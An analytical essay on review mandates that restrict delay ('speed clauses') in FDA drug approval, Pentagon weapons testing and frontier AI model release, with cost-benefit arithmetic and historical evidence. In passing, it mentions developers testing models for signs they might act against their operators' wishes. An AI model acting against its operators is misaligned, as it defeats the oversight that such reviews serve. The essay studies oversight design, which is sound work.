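# What Safety Reviews Miss When Their Mandate Forbids Slowing Deployment

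## What a speed clause is and where such clauses are written

In a safety review, people examine a product for dangers before, or soon after, anyone uses it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines, a Pentagon test office reviews new weapons, and the companies that build the most capable AI models review their own models before release. Each reviewer works under a mandate, the law, order, memo or charter that sets out the review's purpose and what the reviewer may do. Some mandates put speed of adoption ahead of caution, or limit how far a reviewer can slow a release. Congress and successive administrations have written such provisions for drugs since the early 1990s, later for weapons, and most recently for AI.

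People disagree about what speed clauses do. Some think delay is usually the greater harm, so a push for speed corrects a bias in the reviewers. Others think a review that cannot delay anything loses much of its value. Still others think the wording matters less than the reviewers' powers, staff and incentives. The mandates themselves are more varied than this debate suggests, and most are milder.

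### How the reviews normally run

In a drug approval, the company carries the burden of proof. Under section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines until the FDA approves an application. The application contains full reports of the company's safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods and its proposed label. FDA scientists review it, sometimes with advice from a committee of outside experts, and a senior FDA official signs the decision. The agency must refuse the drug if the results show that it is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the application has too little information to tell. The company must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled studies, though a single such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. While the company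 is still testing the drug on people, the FDA can stop a trial with a "clinical hold" if it judges the risk to participants unreasonable.

The armed service that wants a major weapon runs its operational test, in which ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions. Under section 4171 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the test cannot start until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the services, has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The contractor's employees may not take part unless the Defense Department expects them to support the weapon in combat too, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The director then reports an opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Full production must wait for that report, but senior defense officials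 make the decision and may buy a weapon that the director has called unsuitable. Congress's defense committees can see when this happens because they receive the same report, word for word, as the secretary of defense.

No federal statute sets a comparable procedure for AI models. Developers test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and for signs that it might act against its operators' wishes. Most large developers have published a framework that links the results to safeguards. An internal safety group reviews the evidence, outside testers sometimes get early access, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model and with what protections. The same company thus produces the evidence, reviews it and makes the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*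 (2026) describes agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not include every frontier company and made no provision for telling the public about the testing.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can release something harmful or withhold something useful, and drug regulators have often done both. According to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby, FDA reviews in the late 1980s took a median of 29 months, and companies launched more than 70 percent of new medicines abroad first. The FDA later approved some drugs on thinner evidence so that seriously ill people could get them sooner. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) credits that policy with early access to HIV drugs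 and the leukemia drug imatinib. It adds that the people involved in the policy generally accept that some of the drugs will not help the patients who take them.

If the evidence is fixed, a stricter threshold reduces harmful releases only by withholding more useful products. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a product is harmful, H the loss from releasing a harmful product, and B the loss from withholding a good one. Releasing is the better choice when pH is less than (1 − p)B, or equivalently when p is below B/(B + H). If releasing a harmful product would be nine times as bad as withholding a good one, the reviewer should stop anything with more than a 10 percent chance of harm. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, because it moves p closer to zero for good products and closer to one for bad ones. But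 gathering that evidence takes time, and testing a good product withholds it for a while.

The sum is a simplification, since real reviewers can attach conditions and harm comes in degrees, but it helps show where someone who wants faster releases can intervene. They can tell reviewers to weigh the losses differently, limit the time for estimating p, or let somebody skip the estimate. They can also let the reviewer estimate p as carefully as they like but give them no way to act on the result.

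### Four kinds of speed clause

A speed clause is a provision in a mandate that does any of those things. To compare the four kinds, suppose that three weeks before a planned launch, a reviewer finds a fault she cannot yet explain.

A *preference* is a statement that speed matters more than caution, or more than some named risk. The reviewer keeps all her powers, including the power to stop the launch, but if she stops it she will have to defend her decision to superiors who can cite the preference against her.

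A *clock* is a deadline by which the reviewer must act. She can still refuse, but she has to decide yes or no by then, even if she doesn't yet understand the fault.

A *waiver* is the power of someone other than the reviewer to remove a check. The official who holds it can use it before the reviewer finds anything, by cancelling the test that would have exposed the fault, so there is no finding to argue over.

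A *no-hold rule* lets a reviewer look and report but not stop anything, so the launch goes ahead unless someone else intervenes. The rule can be explicit, or it can exist by default because nobody ever gave the reviewer the power to stop a launch. Ordinary weapons testing is partly the default kind. The test director can delay a program until there is an adequate plan and a report, but has no veto once the report is in. So a reviewer's lack of a veto doesn't always result from a campaign for speed.

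This ranking runs from weak to strong according to what the reviewer can still do on paper. In practice, the order may be reversed, since a preference from a superior who controls promotions can put more pressure on a reviewer than a deadline that nobody enforces.

A small budget can produce a hurried review without any speed clause, because too few people have too many files. It can also produce a slow one. BIO blames the long reviews of the 1980s on the FDA's lack of resources. A conflict of interest can produce a lenient review, because the reviewer or the reviewer's employer gains when the product ships. An AI company that reviews its own model has that conflict whatever its charter contains. A rough way to tell these causes apart is to ask what would fix each one. More staff would fix the shortage and an independent reviewer would remove the conflict of interest, but a speed clause would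 still bind a reviewer who had enough staff and no stake in the product.

Real programs combine time pressure with other influences on reviewers, such as staffing and conflicts of interest. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency commits to deadlines it negotiates with the industry. The arrangement eased a shortage of reviewers, but it also added deadlines and made the FDA dependent on money from the firms it regulates. Anyone who finds that drug reviews changed after 1992 has to determine which of these three effects was responsible. The problem is milder in weapons testing. Congress addressed a conflict of interest by keeping contractors' staff out of the tests, but it also required the program being tested to pay for them. Every extra month of testing therefore uses money that the program's managers would presumably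 rather spend on the weapon.

### The drug texts

Few mandates literally forbid delay. Drug law is a good example, because people often cite it as the model of a system that has become faster.

Accelerated approval is the route by which the FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition on an indirect measure of benefit, with proof to follow. Kaltenboeck and colleagues trace the route to the AIDS crisis, when patients with a fatal disease were waiting on long trials. Congress set it out in section 506(c) of the drug law, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. Under that section, the health secretary, in practice the FDA, "may approve" a drug that affects a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumor shrinkage, that stands in for what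 patients care about, such as longer life.

Because the word in section 506(c) is "may," the FDA can refuse approval, and the section sets no deadline for granting it. The provision is best classed as a mild, partial waiver, since it lets the agency postpone one check, direct proof that patients live longer or feel better, until after the company has begun to sell the drug. Congress also limited the waiver. Nothing in the section changes the standards of evidence for drugs, including the "substantial evidence" standard. The FDA may require that the confirmatory trial, which tests whether the drug actually helps patients, be under way before approval. If it requires no such study, it must publish its reasons. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the agency can withdraw the drug by an expedited procedure.

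Two details count against this. The link between the surrogate and the real benefit may rest on evidence from outside controlled trials, so the high standard does not cover every step of the argument. Congress also stated that it intended its recent amendments to "encourage" the use of "innovative and flexible approaches", which is a mild preference.

The review-time goals that accompany the user fees set deadlines and very little else. They are in the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, usually known as the goals letter. The agency commits to "review and act on 90 percent" of standard applications for drugs with a new active ingredient within 10 months, and 90 percent of priority applications for such drugs within 6 months. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the file is fit for review, so a company can expect an answer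 about 12 months after it applies, or 8 months for a priority drug. The deadline shapes the whole review. The FDA writes to the company by day 74 with the problems it has found so far, updates it around the middle of the review, and meets it again near the end. The agency plans to hold any advisory committee meeting at least two months before the deadline, or at least six weeks before it for a priority drug.

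The letter requires a decision by the deadline. In its appendix, the FDA defines "review and act on" as sending a complete action letter after a complete review. If that action letter is not an approval, it must set out what is wrong with the application. No drug is approved by default when the date passes. A timely decision is not always an approval. In its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the FDA reported that it had met all ten of its review goals for submissions received in fiscal 2024. Yet by its preliminary figures, it approved only 76 percent of that year's priority applications and 68 percent of the standard ones in the first round of review.

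The fine print is less neutral than the headline goals. When a company submits a major amendment, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months, once in each review round. It has agreed to do so, with rare exceptions, only if the new material could fix the application and lead to approval in that round. A reviewer who wants three more months just to investigate a worrying signal can't use this extension and must approve or refuse. The next letter may favor approval further. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported in August that the FDA's proposal for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same review-time goals and adds an outside assessment intended, among other things, to reduce first-round refusals. Better applications could achieve that without any loss of rigor, but it is still a target for the outcome of reviews, whereas the existing goals concern their timing.

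One sentence in the drug statute does forbid delay. The FDA division reviewing a drug may not delay an action to wait for information from the agency's field staff, unless it decides the delay is necessary to assure a safe and effective drug. That exception covers nearly every case in which a conscientious reviewer would want to wait.

### The defense texts

In the defense act for fiscal 2016, Congress created a "middle tier" of acquisition for programs that should take two to five years. It is a form of rapid acquisition, the general name for defense routes that skip or shorten the normal steps. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, reproduces the original wording in *Middle Tier Acquisition NDAA Language*. A rapid prototyping program should put a working prototype in the field within five years of an approved requirement. A rapid fielding program uses proven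 technology and should start production within six months and finish fielding within five years. These deadlines are loose because Congress phrased them as objectives.

The waivers in the same section are stronger. Middle-tier programs "shall not be subject to" the military's usual manual for setting requirements or the department's main acquisition directive, unless Pentagon guidance provides otherwise. Program managers also got a quick way to ask Congress to lift any requirement that, in their judgment, "adds little or no value" to managing the program. Each manager was to report to the service's acquisition chief "without intervening review or approval". Congress repealed this section in December 2024 and put a new version in section 3602 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. The new version keeps the time targets and both exemptions, lets managers seek expedited waivers of regulations as well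 as statutes, and drops the line about intervening review.

Neither version stops anyone from holding back a system that fails. Both require the department to demonstrate and evaluate performance, and for prototypes this must happen in an operational environment. The main thing a middle-tier program avoids is the earlier process in which officials argue over what the weapon must do. That could still affect safety, because testers measure a weapon against its requirements and cannot record a failure to meet a requirement that nobody wrote down. The section's early history is also a reason for caution about inferring its effects from its text. In their report on the fiscal 2018 defense act, the congressional negotiators complained that the Pentagon had still not implemented the provision, well over a year after it was due in April 2016.

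Congress came closest to a ban on holds in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*. They cover equipment that troops need at once, for example because they are taking casualties without it. The official in charge aims to award a contract within 15 days and may waive any law or regulation on testing that would "unnecessarily impede" the purchase, but not the rules on spending or any provision that carries civil or criminal penalties. Congress capped the money at $200 million a year for each of the main types of urgent need.

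Testing is still required, but in a reduced form. The procedures must include an operational assessment, and the official who decides on deployment must be told of any way the equipment falls short of the original requirements. But the department may not adopt a rule that makes such a shortfall "the determining factor in deciding whether to deploy". Congress thus ruled out an automatic hold after a failed test, but left the official free to decide against deployment after reading the assessment.

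In a 2014 provision for special operations forces, Congress used nearly the same words but added a sentence that lets the military deploy deficient equipment only if the head of Special Operations Command determines that the deficiency is acceptable for reasons of national security. One identifiable person therefore has to accept the risk. The general procedures contain no equivalent step, so an official can receive the list of defects and deploy the equipment without ever declaring the defects tolerable. This makes the general version the purer speed clause.

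The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 is the bluntest of these texts. It sets out a plan for the Department of War (2026), the administration's other name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

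Hegseth's sentence states an unusual kind of preference. Under an ordinary one, a reviewer would give more weight than before to the loss from withholding a system, but would still estimate the chance of harm from the system under review. Hegseth compared the risks themselves, likelihood and loss combined, for all systems at once. Taken literally, that leaves a reviewer with nothing to estimate. Most readers inside the department will probably take it less literally, as a signal about which mistakes their superiors will forgive.

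In the memo, Hegseth also told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for troops to have the latest models "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate blockers, and gave a new Barrier Removal Board authority to waive requirements not set by statute. He ordered monthly figures on deployment speed, usage and mission impact for the leading projects, but did not ask for a matching count of errors or accidents.

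The memo still leaves statutory requirements in place, including the rules on operational testing where they apply, and it does not bar a tester or commander from rejecting a model. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump also directed the national security agencies in June 2026 to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A Pentagon reviewer with doubts about a model can cite that directive against the memo.

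### The order on frontier AI

Outside the Pentagon, the main federal text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. In section 3, he told several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as the operators of critical infrastructure. In section 3(c), the speed clause, Trump added that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

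This is a no-hold rule for the government's examiners, who may tell the company about a serious danger they find but cannot use the order to stop the release, or even to insist on seeing the model. The 30 days also act as a clock, capping the examiners' time before the model goes to other partners. The Congressional Research Service pointed to gaps that follow from this design: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the window may be too short to identify the risks.

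Section 3(c), however, is an instruction about how to read section 3, which makes it narrower than a ban on licensing. Congress can still require licenses, and elsewhere in the order Trump preserved agencies' existing legal authority. The order also places no limit on developers. Their frameworks usually allow a company to postpone a model or restrict who may use it when test results are bad, although companies differ on who inside has the power to do so. A government examiner who finds a grave problem therefore has to persuade the company, which will decide under rules it wrote and can change.

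## The case that delay is the greater harm

People who defend speed clauses usually begin with the reviewer's incentives. If a reviewer approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, and their relatives and lawyers will want to know who signed the approval. If she holds back a drug that would have saved people, they die of the disease they already had, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with her decision. Every reviewer therefore has good reason to ask for one more study. Defenders conclude that reviewers as a group delay too much and that the delay kills more people than it saves. They argue that reviewers won't correct this themselves, so someone above them has to do it with a speed clause.

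Nearly all the evidence for this argument comes from drugs. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a broad attack on the agency, concludes that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". It relies mainly on comparing American drugs before and after a 1962 law, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" uses, which doctors prescribe for without FDA review.

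### Who gets the blame

The claim about blame is plausible, but the history is mixed. Congress has often attacked the FDA for being slow. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval*, a report by Congress's auditors to a House subcommittee, found that approval took 20 months on average, of which the agency itself used 17, and that other countries had approved some important drugs sooner. In May 2014, according to RAPS, the regulatory professionals' society, a House committee held a hearing on proposals to speed up approvals. Pink Sheet's *Hill Hearing Casts Spotlight On FDA Drug Approval Process* describes another hearing, where the senior FDA official Janet Woodcock had to defend the agency against the charge that it was slow.

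There is even some evidence that disapproving drugs hurt reviewers' careers. In the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1974), Senator Edward Kennedy said that the FDA had transferred 11 current and former employees out of their fields after they disapproved drugs, and that advisory committees had often later supported their decisions. FDA Commissioner Alexander Schmidt answered that transfers could have many reasons, including incompetence and needs elsewhere in the agency, and promised to investigate.

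None of this refutes the claim about blame. A complaint about average review times falls on the whole agency, whereas a harmful drug can be traced to one file and the few people who signed it. But reviewers evidently face pressure both to speed up and to slow down, and the balance can change from one decade to the next, so anyone who wants to correct a bias toward delay should first check that it still exists.

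Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) offers a more direct test. The group, which campaigns for a less restrictive FDA, reports that when the agency and its scientific advisers disagree about a drug, the agency is far more likely to deny it than approve it. The group also describes five cases in which it thinks the FDA was too rigid, for instance about studies from a single region or minor manufacturing problems. The pattern fits the theory, but a denial is a mistake only if the drug was worth having, and five cases chosen by the group can't show how often denied drugs were.

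### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt to measure the loss from delay. Until 1962, the FDA could block a new drug only if the company had failed to show that it was safe, and only within 180 days. Then reports reached America that European mothers who had taken thalidomide had given birth to deformed babies. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the existing law, but Congress responded by requiring proof that new drugs work, giving the agency control over human trials, and abolishing the 180-day limit. These changes were something like the reverse of a mandate that forbids reviewers from slowing deployment.

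Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, first estimated how many new drugs the 1962 drug law had prevented. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see whether something else explained the fall, he fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model assumes that recent prescription volume and spending on doctors determine how many drugs companies want to sell, and that each year companies close about two-thirds of the gap between that number and the number they already sell. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

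Peltzman then used prescription sales to estimate the consumer surplus lost with the missing drugs, meaning how much more they would have been worth to buyers than buyers would have paid. The new drugs introduced in a typical year before the law yielded $51.9 million of surplus annually, compared with $9.9 million for those introduced in a typical year after it. Because a drug stays useful for years, he converted the $42 million annual difference into a lump sum at a 10 percent discount rate and got $420 million for every year the law was in force.

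He weighed this against the money that the law saved people from spending on useless drugs. If such drugs had been common before 1962, he reasoned, doctors would have learned to avoid them, and demand for drugs introduced before the law would have dropped more steeply over four years than demand for those introduced after it. The difference was tiny, and he put the waste at $0.4 million in the first year after a group of drugs was introduced. The net loss came to between $330 million and $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

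Milton Friedman presented the findings in a *Newsweek* column, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). The Cato Institute recounts that by the middle of the decade, critics were calling the slowdown the "drug lag".

The fall in the number of new drugs is hard to dispute, but its cause is less certain. Fifteen yearly observations are few for an eight-year projection, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful without any new law. The estimate of waste also assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works, which is difficult when a disease comes and goes on its own. Peltzman checked this against the judgments of hospitals, state drug panels and a council of the American Medical Association, and his conclusion held. More importantly, he left drug safety out of the article, so his result is evidence that proof of effectiveness is expensive, but much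 weaker evidence about a review meant to find dangers.

### The AIDS campaign

In the 1980s the victims of delay became visible. On October 11, 1988, about 1,500 activists gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* describes the protest as the first national action of the AIDS group ACT UP. Police arrested 175 of the activists, according to *All in Good Time*, a timeline in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV.

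WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) recounts that the protesters had studied a handbook of more than forty pages on drug law and approval routes. "We are simply asking the FDA to do it quicker," ACT UP explained. They were not asking for unproven drugs. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reports that ACT UP also argued that the agency could meet many of the group's demands immediately under existing law. If that was right, much of the delay came from the agency's habits, as the bias argument predicts.

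Within days the FDA announced a shorter path to approval for drugs against life-threatening diseases. In the Los Angeles Times article *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, Jeff Levi of the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force, an ally of the protesters, warned that once a drug is on the market "there is little control over how it is dispensed". His group preferred to expand a program that gave patients drugs while testing continued. The FDA adopted accelerated approval in 1992, and Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty in Accelerated Approval* reports that 278 drugs had used the route by the end of 2021. Of those that used it from 2012 on, 83 percent were for cancers and blood diseases.

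The campaign for faster access to drugs is the most persuasive part of the case for speed, because the people demanding it were the ones who would take the drugs. They knew roughly what they were risking and what would happen if they waited. That consent is missing when a faulty weapon or AI model would harm people who never chose to use it. Even for drugs, the alliance pushing for speed has changed. The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* criticizes companies and patient groups for jointly backing drugs with little evidence and bills that would require less evidence than accelerated approval does.

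### Lives gained from faster review

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let economists measure the effects of faster drug review more directly. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) combined data on drug sales with the FDA's review times and later withdrawals. It estimated that earlier sales brought patients and producers a total gain of $14 billion to $31 billion, and converted that gain into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved.

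They estimated the harm by counting drugs submitted under the first two user-fee acts and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They blamed every withdrawal on the acts and assumed that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Even so, the loss came to about 56,000 life-years, well under half of the lowest estimate of the gain. In a related calculation, Philipson and Sun found a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the least favorable figures, the gain is only slightly larger than the cost.

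The estimate's assumptions about withdrawn drugs favor the critics of speed, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. The life-years gained are calculated from what buyers paid, so a popular drug that did little for its patients would still count as a gain. Some of the benefit also probably came from the extra reviewers whom the fees paid for, and Congress could have funded them without setting review deadlines.

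*Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the wider economy as well as people's health. But the pandemic was an unusually favorable case for speed, since the losses from waiting were enormous and everyone could see them.

### How strict for which disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates how strict a drug regulator should be. Trials of new drugs conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass, whatever the disease. The paper instead estimates the harm to health from approving a useless drug and from rejecting an effective one, then looks for the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

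Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the details in an earlier version. They assume that a drug is initially as likely to be effective as it is to be useless with side effects. Approving a useless drug does each patient 0.07 of harm, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. The harm to each patient from rejecting an effective drug equals the severity of the disease, which they calculated from deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. With these two harms as H and B, respectively, in the release threshold, B/(B + H), a regulator should approve a drug for pancreatic cancer unless the chance that it is useless exceeds about 91 percent, and one for prostate cancer unless that chance exceeds about 42 percent.

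In the 2019 version, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer it was stricter than the convention, at 1.2 to 1.5 percent. In the earlier version, which covered 25 deadly diseases, the best threshold was looser than the convention for 20 of them. The five with a stricter one included the three most common diseases on the list: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease. For HIV it was 2.8 percent, close to the convention, but the data were from 2010, when good treatments existed. The same method would presumably have given a much looser threshold in 1988.

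So the standard is too strict for many dying patients, as the activists believed, and too lax for some large groups of people with milder illnesses. But the results are a poor argument for haste. The model includes the harm from delay, since each additional patient in a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone else. Even so, for 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial was larger than a conventional one with a 90 percent chance of detecting an effective drug. For prostate cancer, it had 2,414 patients in each arm, compared with 1,345 in the conventional trial. The model also treats every drug as either useless with average side effects or simply effective, so it can't represent a drug that works well but occasionally kills.

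### The size of the rare harm

That omission matters because a rare harm can determine whether review saves lives overall. Suppose a typical new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, so that a six-month review delay leads to 500 deaths. Suppose also that 2 percent of such drugs are harmful and that review catches 80 percent of those. If a harmful drug would kill 10,000 people, review prevents 0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 160 deaths on average, 340 fewer than the delay causes. If a harmful drug would kill 50,000, review prevents 800 deaths on average, 300 more than the delay causes. The deaths prevented equal the deaths caused when a harmful drug would kill 31,250 people.

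A shorter review could also change the answer. With the lower death toll, a review that caught as much in less than about two months would be worth having. Many defenders of speed would be happy with such a review, which is close to what ACT UP asked for.

The size of the rare harm is the hardest number to estimate from past experience. If 2 percent of drugs are harmful, an agency that approves 40 a year would let fewer than one harmful drug a year reach the market even with no review, and the worst of these might come once in a generation. A study of ten ordinary years will probably miss it and make review look wasteful. Peltzman's longer study, as Reason described it, compared two extra years of testing with the benefit of preventing a "typical" drug disaster such as thalidomide, but the average depends heavily on the disasters that are not typical.

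### The arms-race version

Hegseth made a military version of the argument in the Department of War memo, writing that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". An adversary may field new systems during a review, whereas a disease does not get deadlier because a regulator is deliberating. The harm from a six-month delay therefore depends on what the adversary does in that time, and it could be far greater than the direct benefit of the system under review.

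His other premise is that early use teaches more than testing does. He called for "continuous field experimentation", in which troops get AI tools at once, report problems within days and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". In a speech at SpaceX, reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Treating them as risks is an attempt to fix the problem of blame, since an official who causes a delay must now answer for a risk too.

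Much of this argument is right. A test range can't reproduce an intelligent enemy or everything that tired soldiers will do with software. AI models also change so fast that a year of testing might certify a version nobody uses any more. But people learn from field use only when they notice the failures. Hegseth's plan ranges from office assistants for three million staff to AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A clerk will quickly see that an assistant has garbled a report, but an error in one targeting recommendation out of a thousand may go unnoticed for months, particularly when the monthly figures cover speed and usage but not mistakes. Winning the race also doesn't help much if the system fails when the enemy attacks it. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk, so nobody can check his comparison as they can check Peltzman's.

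### Acting on a particular finding

The estimates in favor of speed concern the average product. Even if they are all right, they show only how cautious reviewers should be before they know anything specific about the drug or model under review. They don't justify preventing a reviewer who has found something alarming from acting on it.

In the drug example, a hold can be justified even when routine review is not. Take the case with 10,000 deaths, in which routine review leads to more deaths than it prevents, and suppose that reviewers do it anyway and wrongly flag 5 percent of good drugs. When they flag a drug, the chance that it is harmful rises from 2 percent to about 25 percent. Releasing it would then kill about 2,500 people on average, while investigating for another six months would lead to at most 500 deaths. The hold is clearly worthwhile if those six months would settle whether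 the drug is harmful. Under Isakov and colleagues' approach, too, a regulator using even the loosest threshold still rejects a drug whose trial results fall short.

Defenders of speed reasonably reply that the bias affects individual findings too. A frightened reviewer can treat any oddity as a warning. If she flagged half of all good drugs, a flagged drug would have only a 3 percent chance of being harmful, and holding every drug she flagged would cause more deaths than releasing them all. In this example, a rule against holds does better once she flags more than about 31 percent of good drugs.

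That is an empirical claim about the quality of reviewers' warnings, and the studies of average delay don't test it. The argument also depends on milder remedies failing, such as making the reviewer justify a hold in writing or letting a superior overrule her quickly. The gains that Philipson and colleagues measured came from review deadlines, and the FDA could still refuse any drug throughout the period they studied.

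## The case that a review unable to delay loses much of its value

An FDA reviewer who can refuse a drug and a government examiner who can only write to an AI company may run equally good tests and find equally serious faults. Critics of rules that forbid reviewers to delay deployment argue that the examiner's work is still worth much less. They rely on a concept from decision theory called the value of information, which is how much a test improves a decision on average. A test improves a decision only if at least one of its possible results would change what people do. If reviewers can't delay deployment, a finding that would have led to a delay loses some of its value when a weaker response is still available, and all of it when no response is.

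Most people who write about testing AI accept that a review loses much of its value if its findings can't affect decisions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the practical value of tests for dangerous capabilities depends on whether the findings inform decisions about deployment. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove a version of this principle for a company that monitors an AI system already in use. If the company can't adjust its repairs in response to what its evaluations reveal, the evaluations are worth nothing and the company loses whatever it spent on them. It is harder to say how close real reviews come to that condition.

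### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer must release or hold each of a thousand products, 50 of which have a serious defect. Releasing a defective product causes a loss of 60. Holding any product causes a loss of 4 but removes the harm, because the developer uses the time to repair any defect. Without a test, the reviewer has to treat all the products alike. Releasing them all is the better choice, because it causes a loss of 50 × 60 = 3,000, or 3 per product, compared with 4 per product for holding them all.

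If she now has a test that catches 80 percent of defects and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound products, it will flag 40 of the 50 defective products and 95 of the 950 sound ones. About 30 percent of the 135 flagged products are defective, so releasing one has an expected loss of 17.8, compared with 4 for holding it. Only 10 of the 865 products that pass are defective, so releasing one has an expected loss of about 0.7. She should therefore hold the flagged products and release the others. The table compares that policy with two restricted ones. In one, she can only impose a condition, such as a warning label or a limited group of users, and in the other she can do nothing.

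| Permitted response to a flag | Loss on 135 flagged products | Loss on 10 missed defects | Loss per product | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold (costs 4, removes the harm) | 135 × 4 = 540 | 10 × 60 = 600 | 1.14 | 3 − 1.14 = 1.86 |
| Condition (costs 2, halves the harm) | 135 × 2 + 40 × 30 = 1,470 | 600 | 2.07 | 3 − 2.07 = 0.93 |
| None | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 600 | 3.00 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

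The condition preserves exactly half of the test's value because it removes half the harm at half the cost. In the bottom row, the reviewer knows which 135 products to worry about, but the thousand products do as much damage as they would have done without her review.

A reviewer who delayed every deployment would waste the test as much as one who could delay none. In Zhang and Esposito's model, a finding has no value exactly when the best response is the same whatever the finding. The argument therefore also counts against an agency that asks for another study regardless of what the last one showed.

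How much a rule against holds takes away depends on how much a hold costs. If a hold cost 12 instead of 4, a condition would be the better response to a flag, with an expected cost of 10.9, and the rule would take away nothing. If a hold cost more than 17.8, even releasing a flagged product untouched would be better than holding it. People who think delay is usually the greater harm can accept this arithmetic and still favor the rule, but they have to believe that a hold costs nearly three times as much as the example assumes.

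Other speed clauses can also reduce the value of the test. If a deadline leaves the reviewer time to catch only half of the defects, with as many false alarms as before, the test is worth 1.02, even though she can still hold what she flags. A preference for speed can reduce the value further. If her superiors punish holds so severely that she acts as though the loss from each one exceeded 17.8, she will release every flagged product, and her formal power to stop them will add nothing.

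However, the person who finds a fault need not be the one who acts on it. If a superior reads the reports and holds back half of the flagged products, the test is worth 0.93, the same as with the condition. The government's examiners of frontier AI models also rely on others to act, so most of the value of their work depends on how the company responds to bad news.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

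In the example, a hold helps because the developer repairs the product. A hold can also help because people learn something while they wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this argument for decisions about developing land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates it with a forest that its owners could clear for farming. If they wait, they will learn whether keeping the forest is worth 320 or only 60. Clearing it then yields 140 either way. Owners who wait can keep the forest if it is worth 320 and clear it if it is worth 60, so they get 320 or 140. Owners who promise never to clear it get 320 or 60. Owners who clear it immediately can't recover it if it would have been worth 320. With the OECD's probabilities, waiting has the highest expected value.

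Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, show that the gain from waiting is the difference between what later information is worth to someone who has kept the choice open and to someone who has not. After an irreversible release, nobody can use new information to change that release, so for that purpose it is as useless as a test result nobody may act on.

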